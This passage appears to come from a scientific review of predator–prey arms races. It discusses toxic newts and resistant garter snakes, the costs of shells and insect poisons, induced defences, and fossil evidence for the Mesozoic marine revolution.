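A large lead weakens selection on the slower species as well as the faster one. If foxes catch almost every rabbit they chase, being slightly faster rarely saves a rabbit. How long a rabbit lives and breeds then depends mostly on when a fox happens to find it.

In many runs of the model, both species keep getting faster at the same rate, and the share of attacks that succeed settles at a constant value. That value is above half only if prey greatly outnumber predators. If predators starve easily, they get ahead at a lower ratio of prey to predators. The share can approach 100 per cent but never approaches zero. Predators that almost always fail are under strong selection to improve, whereas prey that almost always die when attacked may be under weak selection, as long as attacks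 are rare.

Biologists have cited the life–dinner principle to explain why so many predator attacks fail. In this model, the principle leads to low success only where prey don't outnumber predators by too much, and in nature prey often exceed that limit. McLean and colleagues conclude that the principle holds only if all else is equal. They also cite food web studies which found that traits for catching food typically evolve much faster than traits that protect against consumers, the opposite of what a simple life–dinner principle predicts.

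Humphreys and Ruxton explain failed attacks differently. Under their dicey dinner principle, a predator may break off an attack because it could get hurt. McLean and colleagues add that a predator goes through many more encounters than any one of its prey, so small risks per attack add up and it should be cautious. A low success rate doesn't show that prey are winning the arms race, because it can also mean that predators are careful.

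The models leave out the drawbacks of speed, so both species can keep getting faster without limit. They also leave out changes in population size and predators' choice of victims. The last omission probably makes the prey's response look too strong. If wolves mostly kill old or sick deer, many of the victims would have had few more young, so their deaths do little to select for better defences.

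Strong selection on prey doesn't guarantee fast evolution either, because it can use up the inherited differences it acts on. Queller and Strassmann point out that large populations and short generations supply more new variants, though in the running model the species with shorter generations isn't always ahead. A history with similar enemies also helps. The brown tree snake came from a lineage that had long hunted birds, and when it reached Guam it devastated the island's birds, which had no recent experience of snakes.

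### Vermeij's exception for passive defences

Vermeij also thinks that predators usually lead, except against passive defences such as armour, poison and large size. But he bases this on the fossil record, especially shells that predators drilled or broke. He accepts that predators and prey can change each other within a lifetime, but he finds that over geological time, as the supply of resources has grown, predators with high energy use have gained increasing control over how other species evolve. Prey that are vulnerable at every stage of an attack survive only where they rarely meet predators.

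His escalation hypothesis helps explain the predators' lead, since the strength that lions evolve against hyenas and other lions also helps them bring down zebras. It may also explain why passive defences are different. The ability to digest a particular poison rarely helps a predator fight its rivals, so it has to evolve through selection by the prey that carry the poison.

McLean and colleagues argue that their models apply equally to poisons and the tolerance that predators evolve to them, and to large shells and the more accurate attacks that open them. In their view, which side leads depends on how often the two sides meet and what they stand to lose, whether the defence is speed or poison. They therefore do not expect Vermeij's exception, which suggests that prey with a strong poison should be ahead.

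### Toxic newts and resistant snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, from western North America, have tetrodotoxin in their skin, the same poison that makes pufferfish dangerous to eat. Some newts contain up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people, and the poison paralyses or kills almost every predator. The common garter snake, *Thamnophis sirtalis*, eats these newts in many places, along with other amphibians.

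Tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels, which are proteins that form pores in the outer membranes of nerve and muscle cells. A signal travels along a cell as a wave of electrical charge. When the wave reaches a channel, the change in voltage opens it. Positively charged sodium ions flow into the cell, and their charge opens the next channels along. Tetrodotoxin binds to the outer mouth of the pore and plugs it, so the ions can't enter and the signal stops. The muscles then stop contracting, and the animal can no longer move or breathe.

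The poison works on so many animals because the mouth of the pore is nearly the same in most of them. But a predator can evolve resistance through changes to the few parts of the pore that the poison binds to. The garter snake's muscle channel is a chain of 1,875 amino acids, and the most resistant version found in California differs from the ancestral one at four of them. *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability* (Hague, Toledo and colleagues, 2018) found that blocking half of these channels takes 260 times as much toxin as blocking half of the ancestral ones. The first change to evolve, which arose independently in snakes in California and the Pacific Northwest, raises the amount needed by only 30 per cent.

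Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts and snakes at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the tetrodotoxin in 383 newts and combined the results with earlier tests of more than 2,400 snakes. In those tests, researchers timed each snake as it crawled along a track, injected it with the toxin and timed it again. They measured a snake's resistance by the dose that halved its speed.

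Hanifin and colleagues worked out what would happen if an average adult snake at each place ate one of the local newts. If the toxin cut the snake's speed to less than 15 per cent of normal, the snake would be helpless or dead, and the newt could escape. If the snake kept more than 85 per cent of its speed, the toxin would make no real difference and the newt would die. They called a place mismatched if all its newts fell into the first group or all fell into the second. At such a place, a slightly more poisonous newt is no safer than its neighbours, and a slightly more resistant snake eats no better. The arms race stops, much as it does in the running model when one species is far faster than the other.

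Across the 28 places, those with more toxic newts tended to have more resistant snakes. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the places came in the same order for both traits. The two traits were mismatched in ten places, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. No newt population was too poisonous for the local snakes to eat.

At six of the ten places, the newts had little or no toxin, and the snakes were no more resistant than garter snakes that have never lived with toxic newts. The snakes were ahead there because there was almost nothing to resist, so the result is not a clear win for the predator. These populations probably never entered an arms race, though they may have been in one long ago, after which the newts lost their toxin and the snakes lost their resistance.

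At the other four places, the newts were moderately to highly toxic, and the snakes were the most resistant known. These snakes had got ahead of a strong defence. But the four places lie in only two regions, the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada, and their snakes belong to related groups. Hanifin and colleagues infer that snakes escaped the arms race in this way only once or perhaps twice. The evidence that predators can get ahead of highly toxic newts therefore comes from one or two evolutionary events, although the count includes ten places.

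In four of the 18 places that were not mismatched, only the most toxic newts would slow a snake at all. Newts were not ahead anywhere, even though garter snakes have other food and so could live alongside newts that were too poisonous to eat.

Hanifin and colleagues note that their result conflicts with the life–dinner principle. But the result is a poor test of that principle for ordinary prey, because newts are dangerous prey, for which Dietl and Kelley make an exception. Selection on the snakes can be strong even if they eat newts only occasionally. The newts are a better test of Vermeij's exception, since their poison is a strong passive defence.

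The genetics of resistance may also explain how snakes got so far ahead. If one or a few mutations greatly increase resistance, they can spread quickly and carry a population past its prey in a few steps. Hanifin and colleagues attributed the extreme resistance of one Californian population to a single changed amino acid. Hague and colleagues count four changes in the most resistant version of the channel, which is still very few. The newts at the four places have not caught up, but no obvious physical limit prevents them from doing so, since newts elsewhere are more poisonous.

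### What resistance costs the snakes

The ancestral sodium channel lets muscles work well, but mutations that keep the toxin out can impair the channel. Hague and colleagues compared the crawling speeds of newborn snakes with different versions of the channel. The snakes were born in the laboratory, so selection in the wild had not yet removed the slow ones. The team tested 77 snakes from seven populations in California and 95 from eleven in the Pacific Northwest, and adjusted for body size and place of origin.

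In California, snakes with two copies of the most resistant version of the channel crawled more slowly than snakes with the ancestral version. In the Pacific Northwest, where the resistant channels have fewer changes, Hague and colleagues found no difference in speed. This suggests that moderate resistance slows the snakes little and extreme resistance slows them more. However, an earlier study in the Pacific Northwest found that more resistant snakes crawled more slowly, so something other than this part of the channel may account for some of the slowing there.

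Hague and colleagues produced snake channels in frog eggs to see how the mutations affect the channel. The most resistant channel needed a voltage change about 20 millivolts larger to open, which should make muscles harder to excite. People with an inherited disease that causes muscle weakness have similar shifts in this channel.

del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, studied the common garter snake and a distant relative, *Thamnophis atratus*, which evolved its own resistant channel. They put each species' mutations into a rat channel and found that the channels opened at the normal voltage but carried less current. The reduction was about 30 per cent for the *T. atratus* mutations and 50 per cent for those of the common garter snake. Each open channel was letting less sodium through. The two teams therefore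 disagree about what is wrong with the resistant channel, perhaps because one used a snake channel as the starting point and the other used a rat's. Both found a channel that should be worse at exciting muscle.

In del Carlo and colleagues' tests, muscles from resistant *T. atratus* twitched with about a third of the force of muscles from sensitive snakes of the same species. In the common garter snake, the proportion was about a fifth. The resistant muscles could withstand up to 100 times as much toxin as muscles from sensitive snakes.

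Nobody has yet shown that these losses cause resistant snakes to leave fewer young, but they probably do, because faster young snakes survive better in some garter snake populations. The geography of resistance also suggests a disadvantage. Hague and colleagues report that the highly resistant channel is common where newts are toxic, but in California it gives way to the ancestral channel over about 150 kilometres. If resistance had no disadvantage, snakes moving between populations could spread it into places with harmless newts, and selection would not remove it.

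Because of this drawback, snakes that have won the race may slowly lose their extra resistance. Brockhurst and colleagues cite mismatched newts and snakes as possible evidence that arms races reverse. Hanifin and colleagues are more doubtful, because populations that were losing toxin and resistance should pass through intermediate levels, but the levels in mismatched places were all near the top or bottom of the range.

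### Do the newts respond to the snakes?

The correlation between toxicity and resistance could arise because newts and snakes have driven each other's evolution, or because newts varied for reasons unrelated to snakes and only the snakes adapted. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, tested this with 169 snakes and 138 newts from nine places along the coast of Washington and Oregon. They worked out how closely related the populations of each species were, using genetic differences that selection seems not to affect.

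Snakes were more resistant where the local newts were more toxic, and newt toxicity accounted for about half of the variation in resistance. How closely the snake populations were related did not predict their resistance. Among the newts, relatedness between populations accounted for about four fifths of the variation in toxin, and the snakes' resistance explained none of the remaining variation.

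The geography shows the same contrast. Newt toxicity and snake resistance both rise from north to south, and the midpoints of the two rises are only 64 kilometres apart. The toxicity midpoint is 19 kilometres from the midpoint of the main genetic change among newts, while the resistance midpoint is 310 kilometres from the corresponding midpoint among snakes.

The snakes therefore seem to have adapted to the newts in each place, while much of the variation in newt toxin reflects the newts' ancestry and interbreeding. Temperature and rainfall may also affect the toxin, but they vary along the coast as ancestry does, and nine places are too few to separate the effects. Hague and colleagues still think that an arms race produced the extreme toxicity and resistance in central Oregon. Newts moving out from there could then have spread high toxicity into places where the snakes did not select for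 it.

Newt toxicity and snake resistance were matched at all nine places, so an arms race could still be going on in any of them. But at each one, the average snake would have kept more than half its speed after eating an average newt. Newts were not ahead anywhere in this survey or in the earlier one of 28 places. *The geographic mosaic in parallel* (Reimche, Brodie and colleagues, 2020) found that toxicity and resistance also match in other pairs of newt and garter snake species, so the broad pattern isn't limited to the common garter snake.

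Hague and colleagues suggest several reasons why snakes might respond more than newts. The snakes face deadly prey, and a few mutations can make them much more resistant. Making the toxin is probably more complicated. Biologists have not found the genes responsible, but making saxitoxin, a similar poison, involves up to 26 genes. If many genes each have a small effect, breeding with newts from elsewhere can easily break up a combination adapted to the local snakes.

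*The skin microbiome facilitates adaptive tetrodotoxin production in poisonous newts* links production of the poison to bacteria that live on the newts' skin. If a newt's toxicity depends partly on these bacteria, its young may not reliably inherit it, and selection by snakes would then have less effect.

### How far the exception holds

In a few places, snakes have overcome one of the strongest poisons known, so a passive defence doesn't guarantee that prey stay ahead. But Vermeij's claim is about the general direction of escalation, and one or two exceptions involving one kind of predator are not enough to overturn it. The poison still works against nearly all other predators, so newts in the San Francisco Bay Area, which have lost their protection against garter snakes, may still be safe from most other animals that could eat them.

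We also can't infer much from the newts about armour and large size, the other two defences in Vermeij's exception. Tetrodotoxin works by binding to one small part of one kind of protein, so a few changes there can make a predator resistant. But a crab whose prey evolve shells twice as strong needs larger muscles and a claw that won't break under the extra force, which probably takes many genetic changes and more food. Predators may therefore be more likely to suddenly overcome poisons with a single target than other passive defences.

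Combining defences could make such an escape harder. A newt with a second poison that acted on a different protein would remain dangerous to a snake whose sodium channels resisted tetrodotoxin. Queller and Strassmann similarly argue that a pathogen has to get past every one of its host's defences, which gives complex hosts an advantage that partly makes up for the pathogen's faster reproduction.

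Even a single-target poison can be hard to overcome if the target is essential. The common garter snake and *T. atratus* are only distantly related, but both evolved the same change at one position in the muscle channel. Del Carlo and colleagues take this as a sign that many mutations could keep the toxin out, but few would leave the snake's muscles working well enough for it to survive.

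## What armour and poison cost

Garter snakes that can eat highly toxic newts have weaker muscles, so overcoming a defence can harm the predator. But good defence can be expected to make predation fail only if it is also worth the burden on its owner, which depends partly on how much danger the owner faces. A thick shell may be worth the material on a shore full of crabs but not on one without them.

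The best measure of a defence's cost would be how many more young the animal would leave without the defence if it had no enemies. Biologists can rarely measure this, so they usually measure energy, growth or physical damage instead, and the result can depend on which they choose.

### Kinds of cost

Building a defence takes materials and energy. A snail has to collect minerals and make protein for its shell, and a beetle that makes its own poison needs the enzymes to do it. Some defences also need upkeep. The fluid inside a mussel's shell can dissolve the shell's inner surface. *Food Supply and Seawater pCO2 Impact Calcification and Internal Shell Dissolution* found that the condition of this surface in Baltic mussels depended strongly on their food supply, which suggests that the mussels use energy to maintain it.

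A defence can also slow an animal down or leave it smaller, and a poisonous animal has to avoid poisoning itself. Monarch caterpillars eat milkweed and store its toxins, called cardenolides. These toxins bind to a pump that moves sodium and potassium in and out of animal cells, but monarchs have a version of the pump that resists them. *No-cost meals might not exist for insects feeding on toxic plants* (Pokharel, 2023) reviews other ways that storing toxins may harm insects, such as by weakening their immune systems. Buckeye caterpillars that store more of one group of plant toxins have weaker immune responses, but some other toxin-storing insects show no such effect.

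Finally, an animal may miss opportunities while it defends itself. Some clams stop filtering water when they sense a predator, which makes them harder to find but also keeps them from feeding. An animal that hides may also miss chances to mate.

### Why a cost can be hard to see

Biologists can estimate what share of an animal's energy goes into its shell by multiplying the energy needed to make a milligram of shell by the amount the animal adds in a year, then comparing the result with all the energy it uses. To study poisons, they may repeatedly drain an insect's defensive fluid so that it has to make more, and compare its growth with that of undisturbed insects. They may also raise some insects on food without the chemicals they need to become poisonous. The simplest method is to measure poison and growth in the same individuals and check whether the more poisonous ones grow less.

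This simple method can easily miss a cost. Suppose one caterpillar finds 100 units of food and another finds 60, and each uses a fifth of its food to make poison and the rest to grow. The first puts 20 units into poison and 80 into growth, and the second puts 12 into poison and 48 into growth. Each would have grown 25 per cent more without making poison, but the more poisonous caterpillar is still the larger one, so poison seems to go with faster growth.

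*The price of defence* (Blount, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect for poisons and warning colours. If both use the same limited resource, animals with more of it can be more poisonous and more colourful, even though each defence leaves less of it for the other.

Giving all the animals the same food removes part of the problem, but unlimited food can create another, because an animal may eat more to make up for the resources it uses for defence. Changing the diet can also give misleading results, because insects that specialise on toxic plants may grow badly without the plants' chemicals for reasons unrelated to defence.

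### The energy in a shell

Most of a mollusc's shell is calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk. The mineral contains no food energy, so the animal spends energy only on collecting, moving and depositing it, which is hard to separate from the energy the rest of its body uses. Palmer (1992), in *Calcification in marine molluscs*, estimated it from the large natural differences in shell thickness within two species of shore snail. According to *Molecular mechanisms of biomineralization in marine invertebrates*, Palmer's estimate was 1 to 2 joules per milligram of mineral, compared with 29 joules for the protein that holds the crystals together. In a shell layer that is 95 per cent mineral and 5 per cent protein, the protein would therefore take about as much energy as the mineral.

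Spalding, Finnegan and Fischer (2017), in *Energetic costs of calcification under ocean acidification*, suggest that many groups of animals separately evolved carbonate skeletons partly because carbonate takes less energy to make than organic materials.

In *Latitudinal trends in shell production cost from the tropics to the poles*, Watson, Morley and Peck (2017) estimated the share of energy that seven species of snail and four species of burrowing clam put into their shells. They collected the animals at eight sites between the Arctic and the Antarctic and measured their growth, metabolism and shell content.

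| Age | Snails: share of yearly energy | Clams: share of yearly energy |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.4–9.7% | 0.2–3.4% |
| Second year | 3.3–7.5% | 0.5–2.4% |
| Third year and later | 0.3–4.6% | 0.2–2.0% |

Young tropical snails had the highest shares. Watson and colleagues suggest that these snails face many predators and need to grow quickly to a safer size.

These percentages depend on Palmer's estimate, because the calculation assumes that a milligram of mineral takes 1.5 joules to make. *Molecular mechanisms of biomineralization in marine invertebrates* says that the older figures may be too low, since they leave out much of the energy used to move calcium into place. But even when Watson and colleagues doubled the assumed energy per milligram, the average share over the first six years of life was at most 7.2 per cent in snails and 2.8 per cent in clams.

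The figure is very different for another shore snail, *Tegula funebralis*. *Impact of Ocean Acidification on Energy Metabolism of Oyster, Crassostrea gigas* reports that building the snail's shell may take 75 per cent as much energy as growing its body, and up to four times as much as reproduction.

Both results can be true because an animal uses most of its energy to stay alive. Suppose that of every 100 joules a snail uses, 84.5 keep it alive, 8 go into body growth, 6 into its shell and 1.5 into eggs. The shell takes only 6 per cent of the total, but that is 75 per cent of what growth takes and four times what eggs take. If the snail could put all the shell's energy into eggs instead, it would lay five times as many, so the shell would be worth having only if it made the snail more than five times as likely to survive and breed.

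A real snail probably can't turn shell into eggs so easily, so the true loss should be smaller. Still, a defence that takes a small share of an animal's energy may greatly reduce the number of its young, and figures like those of Watson and colleagues can't rule this out.

### Thicker shells in young oysters

Shells can also limit growth directly. According to the skeleton limitation hypothesis, a mollusc can't thicken its shell and grow its body at full speed at the same time. A thick-shelled animal may therefore stay small for longer, even with plenty of food. This is dangerous for young oysters because crabs prefer small ones.

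In *Eastern oysters alter inducible defense mechanism of shell strengthening with age*, Roney, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) examined how young oysters respond to crabs. In an earlier experiment, some of these oysters had grown up in tanks with caged blue crabs that ate adult oysters, while others had grown up without crabs. The caged crabs could not reach the young oysters, but chemicals from the crabs' waste spread through the water.

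After eight weeks, the oysters raised near crabs had shells about 33 per cent thicker than the others, and the outer layer was 12 per cent harder. After four weeks, Roney and colleagues found no significant difference in thickness or hardness. But the four-week-old shells must have changed in some other way, because they were 41 per cent harder to crush in the earlier experiment. With only ten shells in each group, small differences could also have gone unnoticed.

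In the earlier experiment, oysters raised near crabs were 10 per cent larger than the others at four weeks but 10 per cent smaller at eight weeks. When the eight-week-old oysters spent 30 days in the wild, survival was 300 per cent higher among those raised near crabs. The protection from the shell outweighs the loss in size, at least in waters with many predators.

However, Roney and colleagues did not measure how much energy the oysters used to build stronger shells. They had expected young oysters to make their shells either thicker or harder, since hardening probably takes extra protein, but the older ones did both. This suggests that the protection is worth a good deal of energy, so it doesn't show that stronger shells take little energy to build.

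### Poison from plants and poison made at home

Many plant-eating insects store toxins from their food, and others make their own. Zvereva and Kozlov (2016), in *The costs and effectiveness of chemical defenses in herbivorous insects*, combined 87 results from 33 papers on how such defences affect the insects that carry them. The combined results showed no reduction in growth, survival or reproduction. On average, insects with more poison did slightly better, by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals usually differ).

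This average mostly describes insects that take their poison from plants, because they made up 19 of the 22 species. Making poison had a small but statistically significant negative effect on the three species that produce their own, and all three results came from a single paper.

The results also depended on the method. The apparent benefit of poison came from studies that compared insects with different amounts of stored toxin, which can have the problem of the two caterpillars. Studies that drained the insects' defensive fluid found neither a benefit nor, at first sight, a cost. But some of these insects were leaf beetle larvae, which make a poison called salicylaldehyde from a chemical in willow leaves. The reaction also releases sugar, which gives the larvae energy. When Zvereva and Kozlov excluded these larvae, they found that draining the fluid reduced the other insects' performance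 by 0.29 standard deviations.

In *Condition dependence in biosynthesized chemical defenses of an aposematic and mimetic Heliconius butterfly*, Mattila, Jiggins and Saastamoinen (2022) tested whether making poison has a drawback for *Heliconius erato*, a tropical butterfly that can produce toxins that release cyanide. They raised the caterpillars on a passion vine whose toxins the species can't store, so the butterflies must have made all the poison the team measured.

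More poisonous butterflies developed faster and were heavier as young adults. Poison had no clear relationship with wing shape, immune response or the number of eggs laid per day. The team counted the eggs of 40 females, 30 per cent of which died during the test. Those that died had less poison on average than the survivors.

The result for development is weak evidence that poison has no drawback, since it comes from fewer than 20 butterflies. The butterflies also had as much food as they wanted, and some may have started life in better condition because their mothers put more into the eggs. Mattila and colleagues accept that a drawback might appear if food were scarce.

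*Heliconius* butterflies may also recover some of the resources they put into their poison, because they can break it down and reuse its nitrogen and sugar. Older living butterflies had more poison than young ones, but butterflies that died naturally had similar amounts whatever their age, perhaps because the longest-lived had used some of theirs as food.

The wood tiger moth releases its poison in a defensive fluid, which it can't reuse. Mattila and colleagues cite experiments in which releasing the fluid reduced the moth's reproduction. Dealing with toxins in its food also slowed its development and weakened its warning colours. Pine sawflies that put more into their defensive fluid likewise grow and survive less well. Keeping poison inside the body may therefore harm an animal much less than releasing it at attackers.

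Storing poison can harm the animal that stores it, as monarch butterflies seem to show. Blount and colleagues raised monarchs on four kinds of milkweed, then measured the toxins the butterflies had stored and a chemical that forms when unstable oxygen compounds damage fats in the body. Among roughly 40 adult butterflies, those with more stored toxin had more of this damage.

If the toxins caused the damage, monarchs raised on the milkweeds that led to more stored toxin should have had more of it. Blount and colleagues found no such difference, though the sample may have been too small to show one. The evidence on survival is also unclear. On a milkweed with little toxin, 89 per cent of the monarchs emerged successfully as adults, compared with 20 per cent on common milkweed. But on tropical milkweed, where the butterflies stored about as much toxin as on common milkweed, 62 per cent emerged.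 Milkweeds also differ in nutrients and other chemicals, so toxin alone probably doesn't explain the deaths.

The damage may affect other defences. Male monarchs with more toxin had more conspicuous wings if they had little damage, but less conspicuous wings if they had a lot of damage. Females showed no such pattern, and the experiment did not test whether the damage reduces how many offspring a monarch has.

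### A poison that attracts other enemies

Zvereva and Kozlov also combined 354 results on how well insects' chemical defences work, covering 140 plant-eating species and 124 of their enemies. The defences were highly effective on average, especially against birds, but their effectiveness varied widely between enemies.

| Enemy | Average effect of the insect's poison |
|---|---|
| Predators that eat many kinds of prey | Strong protection |
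| Predators that specialise in a few kinds | No protection |
| Parasitoids that use many kinds of host | No protection |
| Parasitoids that specialise in a few kinds | More attacks |

Parasitoids are insects, such as certain wasps, whose young feed on a living host and eventually kill it. Some specialist parasitoids find caterpillars or beetles by their poison. A poisonous host may also be safer for the parasitoid's young, since birds are less likely to eat it. Insects that release their poison are easier to find from a distance, and they suffer more from parasitoids than insects that keep it inside.

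Zvereva and Kozlov conclude that this extra risk has more effect on the evolution of poison than the resources needed to make it. If parasitoids cause most of the deaths in a population, even a poison that takes no energy to make could reduce fitness.

The studies probably overstate how well poison works in nature. Many tested whether a predator would accept the prey, but a predator can reject an insect after fatally injuring it. Laboratory tests also found stronger effects than field tests. The reported effects became smaller over the years as researchers tested more kinds of enemies, including some that could tolerate or avoid the poison. Predatory bugs, for example, can use their beaks to pierce prey away from the poison glands.

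### Defences raised only under threat

An animal can save resources by building a defence only when enemies are near. Biologists call this an induced defence, and the young oysters' thicker shells are an example. It is most useful when the danger comes and goes and the defence uses a lot of resources.

Suppose armour reduces the number of eggs a snail lays by 10 per cent, and a snail without armour loses 60 per cent of its eggs in a year when crabs come. The table gives the average yearly loss of eggs for different strategies.

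| Strategy | Crabs in one year out of five | Crabs in four years out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Never grow armour | 12% | 48% |
| Always grow armour | 10% | 10% |
| Grow armour on a perfect warning | 2% | 8% |
| Grow armour on a warning that misses one crab year in ten | 3% | 12% |
| Grow armour on a warning that is wrong half the time | 11% | 29% |

An imperfect warning can still save the snail a lot when crabs are rare, but permanent armour is better when crabs are common, unless the warning almost never fails. The example leaves out the resources snails use to detect crabs. Including them would make induced armour slightly less attractive in both cases.

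The warning also has to come early enough. In experiments that Roney and colleagues cite, very young oysters didn't respond to two weeks of exposure to chemicals from predators, although older ones did. If a crab arrives without warning, the oysters' shells will be no stronger than usual. A clam can stop filtering water much faster than an oyster can strengthen its shell, but it can't feed until it starts again.

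Some organisms raise defences that take fewer resources before those that take more. *Plants respond to herbivory through sequential induction of cheaper defenses* exposed ragweed plants to 12 kinds of plant-eating insect, each at seven densities. The plants increased their less demanding defences at lower levels of damage and the more demanding ones only when the damage was greater. This wastes fewer resources on false alarms, but the plant has to survive the first bites.

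Predators could in principle save resources in the same way, by growing stronger weapons only when their prey are well defended. Yet induced weapons are less common than induced defences, a difference that Mougi, Kishida and Iwasa modelled in 2011. One likely reason is that predators must hunt regularly, so they would seldom be able to go without weapons. They can also look for easier prey when they meet a strong defence. A snail may live for months without meeting a crab, but it cannot switch to an easier opponent once a crab attacks.

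### How far natural defences are cheap

The cost of a defence to its owner is separate from the difficulty of overcoming it.

| Defence | Cost to its owner | How an enemy can overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral shell | Usually under 5% of energy in snails and under 4% in clams, but possibly a larger loss of eggs or growth | Grow stronger claws, or choose smaller prey |
| Shell thickened after a warning | Smaller size in some oysters, but little cost when no predators are near | Grow stronger claws, or attack before the shell thickens |
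| Poison stored from food | No average cost in growth or survival, but possible damage to body fats and more attacks by specialist parasitoids | Evolve resistance |
| Poison made and kept in the body | No cost found in well-fed *Heliconius* butterflies | Evolve resistance |
| Poison released during an attack | Fewer young in wood tiger moths, and slower growth in pine sawflies | Tolerate it, or bite away from the glands |
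| Closing up or hiding | Missed food and mates | Search longer, or wait |

Mineral shells and stored plant poisons seem to be a small burden for animals that face many predators those defences can stop. The evidence is weaker for poisons that animals make themselves, because few studies have measured the burden of making them. No defence in the table is clearly free of any burden, and a poison that protects an insect from birds may not be worth its burden where specialist parasitoids are the insect's main enemy.

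These examples probably also make defence look less costly than it generally is. Pokharel points out that natural selection may favour cost-effective traits, which makes their costs harder to detect. A snail lineage that could protect itself only with a very costly shell might have evolved to hide or breed early instead, so biologists would find no such shell to measure. The low cost of existing shells and poisons therefore doesn't mean that every animal could get good protection at low cost.

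## What fossils show about predators and defended prey

Many shells and poisons seem to be a modest burden for the animals that have them. If such defences made predation fail, predators should have become less successful as the defences spread. Fossils let us check this over more than 500 million years, because some preserve the marks of individual attacks. A snail that drills into a clam leaves a round hole in the shell. If a crab breaks the edge of a snail's shell but fails to kill the snail, the snail repairs the shell as it grows, and a jagged scar remains.

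Nearly all of this evidence comes from sea-floor animals with hard parts. It spans the Palaeozoic era (about 540 to 252 million years ago), the Mesozoic (252 to 66 million years ago) and the Cenozoic (66 million years ago to today).

### What palaeontologists can measure

A finished drill hole usually means that the predator ate the prey. Palaeontologists therefore use drilling frequency, the share of shells with a finished hole, as a measure of predation. But this share can change even if drillers kill as many prey as before. Suppose that of 100 clams, drilling snails kill 20 and disease kills 80, so 20 per cent of the shells have holes. Now suppose crabs eat 40 of the clams that would have died of disease. The crabs smash those shells, so 60 whole shells remain, 20 of them with holes, and drilling frequency rises to 33 per cent.

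Drilling frequency also depends on both how often predators attack and how vulnerable the prey are, and most studies can't separate the two. Ishikawa, Kase and Tsutsui (2018), in *Deciphering deterministic factors of predation pressures in deep time*, estimated them separately for drilled shells from two epochs of the Cenozoic. Shells with low spires tended to be more vulnerable.

Repair scars are even harder to interpret, because only survivors have them. In the invented example below, crabs attack some of 100 snails, but no snail more than once.

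| | At the start | More attacks | Stronger shells | Stronger crabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snails attacked | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Snails killed | 20 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| Survivors with scars | 20 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| All survivors | 80 | 75 | 90 | 70 |
| **Share of survivors with scars** | 25% | 33% | 33% | 14% |

A rise from 25 to 33 per cent in the share of snail shells with scars can mean that crabs kill more snails than before, or that they kill half as many. Stronger crabs leave fewer survivors with scars, so scars can be rare even when snails are in great danger.

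Palaeontologists can also study the form of shells. A thick shell with a narrow opening is hard to break, but that doesn't prove predators caused it to evolve. Ridges that strengthen a shell, for example, may also help the animal burrow or stay in place in shifting sand.

Finally, palaeontologists can count groups of predators, usually genera, which are groups of closely related species. A rise in the number of genera doesn't necessarily mean there were more individual predators.

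All four measures miss many predators. A starfish that pulls a mussel open usually leaves no mark, and soft-bodied hunters rarely fossilize. *The demise of large tropical brachiopods and the Mesozoic marine revolution* notes that direct evidence of predation is sparse and often covers only particular kinds of predator.

### The Mesozoic marine revolution

In *The Mesozoic marine revolution*, Vermeij (1977) argued that life on the sea floor changed fundamentally in the second half of the Mesozoic. The change began in the Jurassic (201 to 145 million years ago) and sped up in the Cretaceous (145 to 66 million years ago). Predators that could break or drill shells became more important, and snails' shells became harder to break.

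Several weak kinds of shell declined. One has a hollow in its base where the coils don't fully overlap. Vermeij estimated that 74 per cent of genera had this hollow in a group of snails that lived mostly in the Palaeozoic and early Mesozoic, compared with about 60 per cent in a later group. Another weak kind coils in a flat spiral, like a rolled-up hose. Before the Cretaceous, large flat-coiled snails often lived on the open sea floor. Today almost all flat-coiled sea snails are less than half a centimetre across, and most live among algae, under stones or in the plankton, where shell-crushing predators rarely attack them. On land and in fresh water, flat-coiled snails still grow to 5 centimetres.

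The weakest snail shells have coils that don't touch. Vermeij counted about 20 Palaeozoic genera of snails with such shells. Today about one in 2,200 sea snail species has such a shell, and most of these species live where they are safer from shell-crushing predators, either in very deep water or in sand beside stinging animals such as sea anemones.

Meanwhile, shells with narrow openings, strong ribs and spines became common. Many also had teeth around the opening, which made it harder for predators to reach inside. Vermeij linked these changes to snails' ability to dissolve their own shells from within. As a snail grows, each new coil covers part of an older one, so spines on the older coil would stick into the space where the snail lives. Teeth would also get in the way, because the opening moves forward and leaves them behind inside the shell. A snail that can dissolve these obstacles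 can have a narrow, toothed opening and a spiny surface while still growing. Most older kinds of snail could not, so they had to give up one defence to get another. Vermeij knew of only two snail genera with teeth on the outer lip before the Late Cretaceous.

Some molluscs lost their shells instead. Those alive today tend to be fast, like squid, or poisonous or bad-tasting, like many sea slugs. Vermeij suggested that speed and poison were other defences against the same increase in danger.

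He also compiled the origins of living predators that eat molluscs. Most of the groups that break or drill shells appeared in the Mesozoic, but many took a long time to evolve the ability.

| Predators | First appeared | Could break or drill shells by |
|---|---|---|
| Modern bony fishes | Triassic | Late Cretaceous, or soon after the Cretaceous |
| Moon snails | Triassic | Late Cretaceous |
| Rays | Jurassic | Cretaceous |
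| Crabs | Jurassic | End of the Cretaceous, or soon after |
| Murex snails and their relatives | Early Cretaceous | Late Cretaceous |

These dates fit the idea that predators drove the change in shells, but they are too rough to show which came first. Snails' shells were already becoming sturdier in the Early Cretaceous, before some of the predators in the table could break them. Other shell-crushing predators lived earlier, including sharks with flat teeth in the Palaeozoic and marine reptiles called placodonts in the Triassic.

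Vermeij's evidence from repair scars is weaker. He cited a finding that 19 per cent of young nautiluses, which are living, shelled relatives of squid, had repaired injuries, a higher rate than among the extinct ammonites of the Mesozoic. As the crab example shows, a higher rate could mean either that more animals were attacked or that more survived attacks.

Living animals give better evidence that strong predators and strong shells occur together. *A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans* reports Vermeij's finding that crabs have more powerful claws, and snails have thicker and more ornamented shells, in the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans than in the western Atlantic. But the paper looks for an explanation of the Mesozoic changes in the food supply at the bottom of the food chain.

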